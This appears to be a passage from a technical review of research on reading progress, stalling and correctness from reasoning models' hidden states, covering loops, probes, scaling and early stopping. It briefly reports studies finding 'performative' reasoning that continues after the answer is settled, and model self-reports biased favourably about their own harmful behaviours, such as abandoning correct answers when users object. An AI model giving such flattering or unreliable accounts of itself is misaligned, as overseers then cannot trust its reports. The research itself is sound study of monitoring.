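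Such restarts appeared in 7.4% of the steered responses, and 3.8% of all responses restarted and improved. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. McKenzie and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find 26 features whose activity differed between answers that matched their question and answers paired with the wrong question. Setting all 26 to zero cut the rate of restarts from 7.4% to 5.5%, and setting comparable random features to zero did not reduce successful recoveries. These features therefore contribute to restarting, though most restarts happen without them.

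The model seems to restart mainly because of the text. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. A reader could also have noticed the problem from the text, so the model doesn't need a private signal to restart.

The model's behavior after the restart is harder to explain from the text alone. Under steering, its continuations had an average relevance score of 8.7 with no prior text, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Relevant text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the steering or from the wording of the correction. The experiment tests whether the model stays on topic, and a reasoning model usually does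 so even when it has stalled.

### When the answer is settled but the writing continues

A model may also fail to act on information that is plainly available to it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and gpt-oss-120b. They compared three ways to predict a model's final answer to a multiple-choice question from part of its trace: a probe on the hidden states, a trial answer, and a second language model that reads the text and identifies which answer it indicates, if any.

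The probe learns from the model's own final choices, right or wrong, so it needs no correctness labels. It combines the hidden states of all the tokens so far. Probes on single tokens reached at most 32% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing among four options. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the best probe that combined tokens averaged 88% accuracy across all positions in a trace.

*Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, describes a history question for which the probe predicted the right answer with high confidence before the prompt had ended. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the options several times. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe's prediction shifted sharply from B to C at step 38, just as the model wrote that it had realized something about the syntax.

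Boppana and colleagues call the first pattern performative. They measure it by how much faster the text reader's accuracy rises over a trace than the probe's. If the probe is already accurate at the start, only the reader's accuracy can rise much, so the difference is large. The difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for gpt-oss-120b. On GPQA, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its hidden states and from its text at similar rates.

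On easy questions, a model's first guess is usually its final answer, so a probe can predict that answer accurately while the model is still checking it. Goodfire adds that calling reasoning "performative" does not imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so it puts little pressure on a model to stop early, even when the model is confident. Continuing to write is weak evidence that the model can't use its confidence.

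There is some evidence that the model uses the signal. Traces in which the probe was highly confident had half as many backtracking remarks and sudden realizations as other traces, which is consistent with the steering results of Cheng and colleagues. But individual remarks did not reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction.

### Whether a model knows more about itself than others do

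Self-prediction tests check whether a model has *privileged knowledge*, meaning information about itself that only it has. The tests below cover general self-knowledge (whether a model can answer a question, which tasks it finds hard, or how it tends to behave), not progress within a trace.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict which MMLU questions each model would answer correctly. When the predictor could see the answer, Qwen was better at judging both models, probably because it knew more of the answers. Neither model had an advantage in predicting itself when it saw only the question. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These accuracies are weak evidence on their own, because Llama answers about 78% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success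 would be about as accurate.

Past results from other models were more useful than a model's self-knowledge for predicting whether its answers were right. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the records of eight models, and it predicted whether Llama3.1-8B's answers were right with an AUROC of 0.89. Training on Llama3.1-8B's record alone gave 0.86.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, point out that such tests can miss privileged knowledge because models tend to fail on the same questions. They trained probes to predict a model's success from hidden states at the end of the question, using either its own states or another model's. Across all questions, a model's own states had little or no advantage. But any two models both succeeded or both failed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a sign that one would succeed was usually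 right for the other too.

Ashuach and colleagues also compared hidden states on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own hidden states predicted its correctness about 5% better than the other model's did on factual questions, but still no better in mathematics. This selection may exaggerate the factual gap, because a sign that the other model succeeded now implies that the first one failed, though such a sign would itself be specific to a model. Plausibly, the results differ because models have learned different facts, whereas any model can detect what makes a mathematics problem hard from the problem itself.

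*Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, November 2026) describes a similar test on models that answer questions about images. It tests whether probes on a model's hidden states can predict which kinds of task that model finds harder than other models do. The score is a correlation that removes the difficulty all models share, so 0 means no information about the particular model. Before the models had attempted any question, probes on three models scored −0.38, −0.24 and +0.22 across 31 kinds of task, and none of these scores was reliably above zero. On a second set, which varied image quality and the number of objects, one model's probe scored +0.44, but probes on the other two models' hidden states predicted that model's weaknesses nearly as well (+0.35 and +0.33). The probes had few examples to learn from, so they could have missed a weak signal.

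Information specific to each model did appear once it began answering. Kim and Moon averaged the probability that each of 26 models gave to its own answers on five questions of each kind, without checking whether the answers were right. This label-free score averaged +0.26, while the same score taken from other models was about zero. The models' advance predictions of their own accuracy scored +0.12, and the confidence they stated just after answering scored +0.13. The models' self-reports therefore left out most of the information in their answer probabilities.

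Self-reports about behavior are even less specific to the model making them. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how often models show behaviors such as abandoning a correct answer when a user objects, and asked the models to predict these rates in different situations. The correlation between a model's predictions and its actual behavior was 0.04. Showing the model the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behavior better still, at 0.35.

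Models did answer differently about themselves on tests where a high rate is harmful, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that such self-reports mostly reflect a general idea of how AI assistants behave, with a favorable bias. To apply their method to progress, one could interrupt a reasoning model partway through a trace, ask whether it is getting closer to a solution, and compare its reply with that of another model given the same text.

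## How reliability changes with model size

Most of the evidence on hidden-state signals comes from models that are probably much smaller than the leading systems. Whether a signal also works in those larger systems depends on four things that can change separately as models grow: how often models stall, how well a method without correctness labels detects stalls, how well a probe trained on correctness labels performs, and how well models act on the signal or report it.

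A monitor can become less useful when the model gets stuck less often, even if the monitor is just as accurate. On a 32-billion-weight Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the loop detector of Duan and colleagues raised an early alarm for 72% of the looping traces and a false alarm for 30% of the normal ones. If 45% of all traces contain a statement loop, as with the 7-billion-weight version of that model, about two thirds of the alarms are right. If only 4.3% do, as with Qwen3-32B, about one alarm in ten is right, although the detector's AUROC is the same.

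Two other studies compare probes across sizes. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained probes on hidden states at the end of a question, before the model wrote anything. Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, measured the paths of hidden states in three sizes of Qwen2.5, none of them a reasoning model. The table lists their main results alongside those of earlier studies. "8B" means 8 billion weights.

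| Quantity | Measure | Results by size |
|---|---|---|
| Stalling | Outputs with statement loops, Qwen3 (Duan and colleagues) | 8B: 10.4%; 14B: 5.4%; 32B: 4.3% |
| Stalling | Outputs with numerical loops, Qwen3 (Duan and colleagues) | 8B: 18.9%; 14B: 22.0%; 32B: 26.4% |
| Detection without correctness labels | AUROC of StALT on MATH-500, Qwen3 (Furuya and Tanimura) | 1.7B: 0.78; 4B: 0.69; 8B: 0.74 |
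| Detection without correctness labels | AUROC of StALT on GPQA, Qwen3 (Furuya and Tanimura) | 1.7B: 0.60; 4B: 0.70; 8B: 0.72 |
| Detection without correctness labels | Looping traces caught early, distilled Qwen (Duan and colleagues) | 7B: 74%; 14B: 76%; 32B: 72% |
| Trained probe | AUROC at the last token, Qwen2.5 (Yuan and colleagues) | 1.5B: 0.92; 3B: 0.95; 7B: 0.67; 14B: 0.76; 32B: 0.96; 72B: 0.98 |
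| Trained probe | AUROC from the first fifth of the answer, Qwen2.5 (Masoomi and colleagues) | 0.5B: 0.88; 1.5B: 0.77; 7B: 0.88 |
| Trained probe | AUROC from the question alone, trivia, Llama 3 (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 8B: 0.80; 70B: 0.83 |
| Use | Responses that recover from steering, Llama 3 (McKenzie and colleagues) | 8B: under 1%; 70B: 3.8% |
| Report | AUROC of stated confidence, trivia, Llama 3 (Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues) | 8B: 0.50; 70B: 0.58 |

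### How often models stall

Pipis and colleagues report that larger models tend to loop less, while Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and size on LoopBench. The two findings are compatible because LoopBench's total combines two kinds of loop that change in opposite directions as models get larger. Between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, outputs with statement loops fell from 73 to 30 out of 700, while outputs with numerical loops rose from 132 to 185. The total barely changed, from 29.3% to 30.7%. Each change in loop type is more than three standard errors, so neither is likely to be due to chance. Pipis and colleagues used competition problems, which rarely require hundreds of digits, so most of the loops they counted were probably repeated statements.

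It is less clear why numerical loops become more common. On some problems, the smaller model may get stuck repeating an argument before it reaches the long calculation, while the larger model reaches the calculation and gets stuck repeating digits. Comparing the two models problem by problem would test this. Some of the extra "loops" could also be correct, since a more accurate model will correctly write out the digits of a repeating decimal. Reasoning training doesn't seem to be responsible, because the ordinary chat versions of Qwen2.5 also had numerical loops in more outputs at 32B (24.8%) than at 7B (19.0%) or 14B (17.9%).

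Training affects loop rates more than size does. Among LoopBench's reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion weights, total loop rates range from 15.4%, for a Qwen3 model distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1, to 62.0%, for the older distilled Qwen. The 32-billion-weight model in that older series still has a rate of 50.0%. Pipis and colleagues found that distilled students loop even when their teachers rarely do, so comparing a small student with its large teacher doesn't separate the effect of size from that of distillation.

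Loops are much rarer on ordinary questions. On a sample from SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, the distilled Qwen models looped in 7.5% of outputs at 7B, 7.3% at 14B and 4.5% at 32B. No model looped on more than three of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which is too few to show a trend.

These counts leave out stalls in which the model doesn't repeat itself. The closest evidence comes from Bachmann and colleagues, who found that the chance of success rose steadily in 36% of Qwen3-32B's correct traces and 15% of Qwen3-0.6B's. However, for each model, they chose problems it solved only some of the time, so the two models may have worked on different problems.

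### Detection without correctness labels

The average reliability of StALT, the score based on weighted movement from token to token, hardly changes with model size. Over all five sets of questions that Furuya and Tanimura used, its mean AUROC is 0.74 for Qwen3-1.7B, 0.74 for Qwen3-4B and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. Ranking shorter outputs higher gives 0.73, 0.72 and 0.72. On MATH-500, StALT's AUROC falls from 0.78 to 0.69 between 1.7B and 4B, but ranking by length also falls, from 0.78 to 0.71, so the cause probably affected the traces as a whole and not just StALT.

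The rise on GPQA looks more like an effect of size, but it could come from guessing. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. Furuya and Tanimura's precision figures imply that the 1.7B model answered about 35% of the questions correctly and the 8B model about 50%. Suppose that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If it knows a share k of the answers, its accuracy is

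accuracy = k + (1 − k)/4

An accuracy of 35% gives k = 0.13, so about 62% of the right answers are lucky guesses. An accuracy of 50% gives k = 0.33, and a third of the right answers are lucky. No signal inside the model can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. A score that perfectly separated knowing from guessing would still rank a lucky guess above a wrong answer only half of the time, so its AUROC would be

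AUROC = f + (1 − f)/2

where f is the share of right answers that the model knew. The result is 0.69 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. StALT reached 0.60 and 0.72, so its improvement is no larger than one would expect from a drop in lucky guesses. Real models can also narrow down the options before guessing, so these limits are only rough.

Comparing models from different families would have suggested the opposite trend, that reliability falls as models get larger. The largest model in the experiments, gpt-oss-20b, had an AUROC of only 0.60 on both MATH-500 and GPQA. On MATH-500, SmolLM3-3B and all three Qwen3 models scored higher.

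Masoomi and colleagues compared several scores on the same 86 math questions, half from the easiest level of MATH-500 and half from the hardest. Besides Chain-of-Embedding, they tested scores from LLM-Check, a method for detecting hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC for complete answers.

| Score | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the chosen tokens were) | 0.78 | 0.55 |
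| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Spread of the hidden states at one layer | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Attention pattern at one layer | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| CoE-R | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| CoE-C | 0.75 | 0.76 |

The two simplest measures of uncertainty became much worse in the larger model, while CoE-R went from useless to fairly good. Label-free scores therefore don't all change in the same direction as model size increases. A user who chose a score by testing the 0.5B model would have got good results on the larger model with the spread of the hidden states, but bad results with perplexity.

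The detector for statement loops performs about equally well across model sizes. Detection rates differ only slightly, and the false-alarm rate did not fall as models grew (24% at 7B, 28% at 14B and 30% at 32B). With about 50 traces of each kind per model, these differences could all be due to chance. Duan and colleagues excluded any model with fewer than 50 loops. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B are missing from the test, presumably because they looped too rarely, so the comparison covers only large models that still loop often.

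### Probes trained on correctness labels

Yuan and colleagues found that their probes were very accurate for models with 1.5B and 3B parameters, much less accurate at 7B and 14B, and very accurate again at 32B and 72B. They suggest that mid-sized models make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder to separate from correct reasoning, and that larger models represent errors more clearly.

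The models' accuracy offers a simpler explanation for the dip in AUROC. The four models with high AUROCs solved between 33% and 53% of the training problems, and the two with low AUROCs solved 62% and 65%. The 72B model's low accuracy suggests that many of its outputs were cut off or misgraded, and a probe can easily detect a cut-off output. AUROC may have dipped for the two more accurate models because their outputs were mostly complete.

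The figures for the largest models are also less certain than those for the smallest. Each comes from cross-validation on 100 problems (training on four fifths and testing on the rest, in rotation), and Yuan and colleagues used the same scores to choose the best layer. When they tested the 1.5B probe on 200 new problems, its AUROC dropped from 0.92 to 0.72. They report no test on new problems for the 14B, 32B or 72B models.

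When attempts at the same problem are compared, so that difficulty is constant, the probe does not separate right from wrong attempts better in larger models. The gap between its scores for wrong and right attempts was 0.55 standard deviations at 3B, 0.63 at 7B and 0.13 at 14B, equivalent to AUROCs of roughly 0.65, 0.67 and 0.54. Each figure is based on 13 to 18 problems, so even the drop at 14B may be due to chance.

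Size may also affect when a signal appears. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the average error scores of right and wrong traces was largest after the first step, at 0.41. In Qwen2.5-7B, it grew from 0.11 to 0.38. Yuan and colleagues describe the smaller model as committing early to a flawed path and the larger one as accumulating evidence of error. But the 3B probe may have detected only that a problem was hard, and comparing one model of each size can't establish a trend. The 7B reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 resembled the ordinary 7B model, with an AUROC of 0.69 after the first step and 0.85 at the end.

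*What Am I Missing?* gives conflicting results on whether calibration improves with size across three Qwen3 models. The model pauses to write a question about its own reasoning, and a probe uses the hidden states from before and after the question to predict how often continuations will succeed. The paper says that calibration improves steadily with size, with the Brier score falling from 0.157 at 1.7B to 0.121 at 14B. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. But an appendix table shows no clear improvement, with scores of 0.197 at 1.7B, 0.209 at 4B and 0.195 at 14B.

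Even a real drop in the Brier score could come from a more accurate model rather than a better probe. A probe that always predicts the model's overall success rate p has a Brier score of p(1 − p). That is 0.24 for a model that is right 60% of the time and 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time, although the probe can't tell correct traces from incorrect ones in either case.

The correlation between the probe's score and correctness, reported in the same appendix, is a better sign of improvement. It was 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.24 at 4B and 0.33 at 14B. But the probe explained 80% of the variation in its validation data for the two smaller models and only 55% for the largest. The 14B probe had 556 training examples, compared with 988 and 1,533 for the others, which may explain the lower figure.

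### Reading the question and its difficulty

The question-only probes are the main evidence that correctness becomes easier to read in very large models. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues averaged the hidden states for questions that a model later answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and used the difference as their probe:

score(h) = (h − m) · w / |w|,  w = average(right) − average(wrong)

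where m is the midpoint between the two averages. They trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on five other sets.

| Questions | Llama 3.3 70B | Best of the five smaller models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Olympic medals | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K | 0.50 | 0.60 |

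The 70B model has a clear lead only on Olympic medals, and it is worse than four of the smaller models on birth years. The 70B model and the 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 both average 0.75 over all six sets, and the 7B and 8B models average between 0.72 and 0.74. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues call the signal strongest and most consistent at 70B, partly because probes trained on one set of questions transferred to the others more often. That description fits the factual questions but not mathematics, where the 70B model's probe was at chance.

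The GSM8K result is weak evidence about reasoning models. The six models solved only 11% to 44% of the problems, so low for these models that they probably answered without writing out their reasoning. The probe also gives every attempt at a question the same score, so it could not detect when an attempt stalls, even with an AUROC of 1.

The same limit applies to signals of difficulty. Masoomi and colleagues measured the *effective dimension* of a trace, the number of directions needed to account for most of the variation in its hidden states. If ν₁, ν₂, ... are the variances along the trace's main directions, from largest to smallest, the effective dimension is the smallest k for which

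(ν₁ + ... + νₖ) / (ν₁ + ν₂ + ...) ≥ 0.95

With variances of 80, 12, 5 and 3, two directions account for 92% and three for 97%, so the effective dimension is 3.

Traces on hard problems had a higher effective dimension than traces on easy ones at every model size. The average gap was 52 at 0.5B, 79 at 1.5B and 129 at 7B. Predicting from effective dimension whether a problem was easy or hard gave AUROCs of 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96. The confidence intervals overlap (0.82 to 0.97 at 0.5B and 0.92 to 0.99 at 7B), so the increase in AUROC is suggestive at most. Length may explain part of the gap, because hard problems usually get longer answers and a trace of n tokens has at most n − 1 directions of variation.

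Masoomi and colleagues also trained a probe to predict correctness from the position and speed of the path. Its results depend heavily on the choice of questions, half of them very easy and half very hard. Judging by how often each model solved the easy and the hard questions, a score based only on the easy-or-hard label would have an AUROC of 0.78 for the 0.5B model, 0.84 for the 1.5B model and 0.80 for the 7B model. After a fifth of the answer, the probe reached 0.88, 0.77 and 0.88, so for the 1.5B model it did worse than the label alone.

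### The shape of traces at 8B and 70B

Anderson (2026, *The Geometry of Thought*) compared over 25,000 traces from Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B in law, science, programming and mathematics, and concludes that scale reorganizes reasoning in some subjects but not others. In law, the effective dimension fell from 501 in the smaller model to 274 in the larger one, and the movement from start to end became more similar across traces, with the average cosine rising from 0.72 to 0.94. The effective dimension stayed at 501 in mathematics and went from 237 to 235 in science. If this is right, a geometric score might have to change with model size in law but could stay the same in mathematics.

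The evidence for a reorganization of reasoning is weak. Anderson computed the 501 and 274 from the hidden states at the last token of each prompt, so they measure how much the prompts differ before the model starts reasoning. The value 501 also appears in three of the eight combinations of subject and model, even though one model's hidden states have 4,096 numbers and the other's have 8,192. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. A program would return 501 if it examined only the first 500 directions and never reached 95%.

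A second measure has a similar problem. Anderson divides the dimension across prompts by the typical dimension within a trace, and reports that this ratio fell from 9.82 at 8B to 0.98 at 70B in law, and from 4.65 to 1.03 in science. The paper calls this fall "untangling". Since 501/51 is 9.82 and 237/51 is 4.65, the dimension within a trace was apparently 51 in both subjects at 8B, which suggests that the calculation was limited to 50 directions. At 70B, the dimension within a trace was about 280 for law and 230 for science. The "untangling" may therefore come from lifting that limit between the two runs.

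The similarity of start-to-end movement in law doesn't depend on those limits, but it could have a mundane cause too. Answers were cut off at 512 tokens. If the larger model finished more of its answers within that length, more of its traces would end on the same closing token, and their final hidden states would be more alike.

One of Anderson's measurements was about the same in both models and all four subjects. The cosine between one token-to-token movement and the next was between −0.40 and −0.42. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and attributes it to the transformer architecture. But a negative value is what one would expect if neighboring hidden states had nothing to do with each other. For independent states with variance σ², the middle state enters the first movement with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so

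average cosine ≈ −σ² / (2σ²) = −0.5

A value of −0.4 means neighboring states are only slightly related, probably because each one mostly represents its own token. This matters for scores such as StALT because it suggests that ordinary changes from word to word make up much of the movement at both 8B and 70B. Anderson did not test whether any of the measures predicts a correct answer at either size.

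### What larger models do and report

Among the five models that McKenzie and colleagues steered off topic, only Llama-3.3-70B recovered at a substantial rate. Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2 each recovered in less than 1% of responses. If recovery grew gradually with size, we would expect to see some at 27B. It might appear only above a certain size, or it might depend on how Meta trained the 70B model. McKenzie and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of size from the effects of architecture and training.

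The experimental setup differed too. The 70B model was steered at layer 33 of 80, which left 47 later layers in which it could counteract the steering, compared with 13 in Llama-3.1-8B and 24 in Gemma-2-27B. The measure counts only responses in which the model says it is starting again, so it would miss a smaller model that returned to the subject without saying so.

An instruction to stop and get back on track raised the share of restarts in the 70B model from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the effect was larger in larger models. Larger models may monitor themselves better when asked, or they may just follow the instruction more readily. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B on artificial examples of self-correction, it also restarted more often, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

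The reliability of self-reports did not rise steadily with model size. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked each model for the probability that it would answer a question correctly. Averaged over the six sets of questions, the AUROC of this stated confidence was 0.67 for the 70B model, 0.56 for the 32B reasoning model, and between 0.52 and 0.60 for the 7B and 8B models. Two of the 7B models did better than the 32B model. The 70B model's stated confidence reached 0.91 on simple arithmetic, above the 0.84 of the probe on its hidden states, but only 0.58 on trivia, where the probe reached 0.83. So a larger model can report more of what an observer could read from its hidden states, but this depends on the subject.

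There is no good evidence that reliability improves further in frontier models. In tests by Blandfort and Pawar, models' predictions of their own behavior were barely related to their actual behavior. No reasoning model in these experiments was asked partway through a trace whether it was making progress.

### Why size is hard to isolate

Models of different sizes usually also differ in other ways that affect these measurements. The most obvious is accuracy, which changes how many right answers are lucky guesses, the score of a constant prediction, and how the right and wrong traces divide between easy and hard problems. On a fixed problem set, a larger model's wrong traces come from a smaller, harder group of problems. The AUROC can then go up or down even if the larger model's hidden states carry as much information about each attempt as the smaller model's.

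Models of different sizes in the same family are often trained differently. The Qwen team distilled Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B from larger models but trained Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning, so differences between 8B and 32B may partly reflect the training method. This probably doesn't explain the fall in statement loops, because most of it, from 10.4% to 5.4%, occurs between the two distilled models. The Llama comparisons have the same weakness. Anderson's two models come from different releases, as do the two used by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose 8B model also seems to lack the instruction training of the 70B one.

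Trace length doesn't change consistently with model size. In thinking mode, the Qwen3 models in *What Am I Missing?* wrote an average of 1,380 tokens on GSM8K at 1.7B, 2,327 at 4B and 2,699 at 14B. On MATH-500, the averages were 5,074, 6,897 and 4,611. Any score that depends on length will shift with these averages. A fixed token limit also cuts off a different share of each model's traces.

*Numerical precision* matters because researchers with little hardware tend to compress large models and leave small ones uncompressed. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. Even the common 16-bit format bfloat16 stores numbers between 128 and 256 only to the nearest whole number, so if one coordinate of a hidden state moves from 200.1 to 200.4, the recorded change is zero. Rounding alone could therefore make a score that measures small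 movements less reliable.

Size is ambiguous for some models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has about 21 billion weights but uses only about 3.6 billion of them for each token. If size means the weights used per token, the model is close to SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B, and its low StALT figures are weak evidence about large models.

### A test that would isolate size

A good test of the effect of model size would start from base models of one family in at least four sizes, trained on the same data. Each would get the same reinforcement learning on the same problems, without distillation. The researchers would then run all the models at the same numerical precision, with the same sampling settings and a generous token limit, and set aside any trace that reached the limit.

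If all models attempt the same problems, the larger ones will be right more often, but if each model gets problems that it solves about half of the time, the larger ones will get harder problems. Running both versions would show whether a trend with model size depends on how the problems are chosen. Each model should attempt each of its problems many times, so that the researchers can compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. With 100 problems and 64 attempts at each, half of them right, the standard error of the within-problem AUROC would be about 0.01 if the signal is similar across problems, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.05 between two model sizes.

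To measure stalling itself, the researchers would estimate V, the chance of success from the current point, at regular intervals. This is the expensive part. Ten points per trace with 32 continuations each would require 320 continuations for every trace, so they would probably do it for a few hundred traces per model. They could then compare all four quantities on the same traces, with use and report measured separately:

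| Quantity | Measurement at each size |
|---|---|
| Stalling | Share of tokens in stretches where V stays flat and the answer is unsettled |
| Label-free score | AUROC for stalled against progressing stretches of the same problem, with the formula and its sign fixed in advance |
| Trained probe | The same AUROC, with equal numbers of training examples and hidden states reduced to the same number of dimensions |
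| Use | Change in how often the model switches approach when researchers raise or lower the signal by one standard deviation |
| Report | Correlation between V and the progress the model reports when asked |

Comparing the probe with a classifier that reads only the text would show whether the hidden states add anything at each model size. The comparison matters because larger models may also write more clearly about their own difficulties. If the text classifier improved as fast as the probe, there would be less reason to use a large model's hidden states than a small one's.

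### Above 70 billion weights

Few experiments on hidden states use models with more than 70 billion weights. The 72B model of Yuan and colleagues is barely larger and is not a reasoning model. Boppana and colleagues probed gpt-oss-120b and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1, which shows that probing open reasoning models of this size is possible. But their probes predicted the model's final choice. Such probes can show that a model has settled on an answer, but not whether a model that hasn't settled is still making progress.

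Outside researchers can't access the hidden states of closed models, so they can study only the text and cannot compute StALT or train a probe. LoopBench includes several closed models from 2025. With thinking turned on, Claude Opus 4.1 looped in 4.7% of its outputs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 5.3%. These rates are far lower than those of most open reasoning models, and nearly all of the closed models' loops were loops of digits. Duan and colleagues interpret the lower rates as a sign of greater robustness. The true rates may be higher, because companies often show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which might omit a loop in the full trace. The companies also did not disclose the models' sizes, so these results can't be used to extend the trend found in open models.

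## Acting on the signal: stopping, restarting or changing approach

When a detector flags a stall, a system can stop the trace, start the problem again, or push the model toward a different approach. Any of these can spoil a trace that was going well, so it matters how many of the alarms are right. If a share π of all traces has the problem, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the others, then

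share of alarms that are right = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Yan and colleagues' UPAIR system flagged 64.3% of wrong traces and 5.4% of right ones. Duan and colleagues' loop detector caught 76% of loops in a 14-billion-parameter model and raised false alarms in 28% of normal traces. The table applies these rates to 1,000 traces.

| Detector | Traces with the problem | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
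|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPAIR | 250 | 161 | 41 | 80% |
| UPAIR | 50 | 32 | 51 | 39% |
| Loop detector | 30 | 23 | 272 | 8% |

In the second row, right traces outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. With the less favorable rates from the proxy comparison by Yan and colleagues (82.1% of wrong traces flagged and 32.9% of right ones), only 12% of the alarms in that row would be right.

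The ratio of false to true alarms also determines how safe a response has to be. Changing strategy raises accuracy if the chance of correcting a wrong trace, divided by the chance of spoiling a right one, is greater than this ratio. The ratio is a quarter in the first row, 1.6 in the second and about 12 in the third. A detector like the third could still trigger a harmless second check, such as a search for repeated text, but it should not end traces by itself.

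### Setting a threshold without correctness labels

The threshold determines both s and f. One way to set it without labels is to score a sample of ordinary traces and flag the top 5%. This limits false alarms, because if at least half of the traces are right, the flagged 5% can include at most 10% of the right ones. But the rule will flag about 5% of traces even if none of them is stuck. UPAIR's comparison with a trace's own first few steps adapts to the problem, but if a trace's uncertainty starts at the maximum and stays there, it never rises above its starting level.

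The model's own final answer can serve as the reference for early stopping. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, call a question *lost* if the model would answer it correctly after full reasoning but answers it wrongly when stopped early. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to work out a person's age, which was 109. It answered 112 when interrupted after 256 tokens and 109 after 512, then kept reasoning until token 1,060. Stopping at 256 tokens would lose this question. Dong and colleagues select stopping rules that, with a chosen level of confidence, lose at most 5% of questions.

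They need the correct answers to count the losses, but an upper limit doesn't require them. A question can be lost only if the early and final answers differ, so

share of questions lost ≤ share of questions on which the two answers differ

An operator could measure the right-hand side by letting the model finish its reasoning on a sample of unlabeled questions. This limit is stricter than necessary because it also counts questions where the early and final answers are both wrong, or where only the early one is right. A rule chosen this way would therefore save fewer tokens.

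Either kind of calibration can fail when the task changes. When Dong and colleagues calibrated a rule on one benchmark and used it on another, it lost more than the permitted 5% of questions in 18 of 44 pairs of benchmarks. A token limit that suits school arithmetic can cut off a competition problem, and a confidence level that usually indicates a right answer on one kind of question may be common among wrong answers on another. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses below 5% in every pair, but it required labeled questions. Without labels, an operator could let a small share of traces run to the end and check whether early and final answers begin to disagree more often.

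### How much early stopping could gain

A perfect forecast of the final answer would not be enough to decide when to stop. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, show that the expected gain in accuracy from stopping at step t is

gain = (chance that the answer given now is right) − V(t)

where V(t) is the chance of success if the model continues. Two traces can both have V = 0.5 while their current answers have a 75% and a 25% chance of being right. Stopping helps the first and hurts the second. A probe trained on final correctness estimates only V, while the probes of Zhang and colleagues estimate whether an intermediate answer is right. The decision needs both.

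Zhou and colleagues also point out that V(t) is already an average over everything the model might write next, so no signal available at step t, in the hidden states or the text, can show that V will rise on average. For example, if V is 0.5 and half of the possible next steps would raise it to 0.7, the other half must lower it to 0.3 on average. A signal could at most show whether V is likely to move at all, which is still useful because V doesn't move during a stall.

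Zhou and colleagues measured how much a model could gain by stopping early. They found 379 points where a 1.5-billion-weight model already had the right answer to a MATH-500 problem, and continued from each point four times. The model lost the right answer in 3.6% of these continuations. They then simulated an ideal rule that uses the correct answers to stop each trace at the best point. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% and saved 39% of the tokens. With a 7-billion-weight model, it raised accuracy from 77.5% to 80.0% and saved the same share. Each gain amounts to two additional correct traces. None of the 44 practical rules they tried on the smaller model, including fixed token limits, raised accuracy while using fewer tokens.

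Guan, Li and colleagues studied ideal stopping rules on a much larger scale in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (October 2026). They cut traces from six models about every 256 tokens and sampled 16 answers at each cut. They then calculated the accuracy an ideal rule could reach with a given number of tokens. With full reasoning, accuracy was 72.3%.

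| What the ideal rule chooses | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

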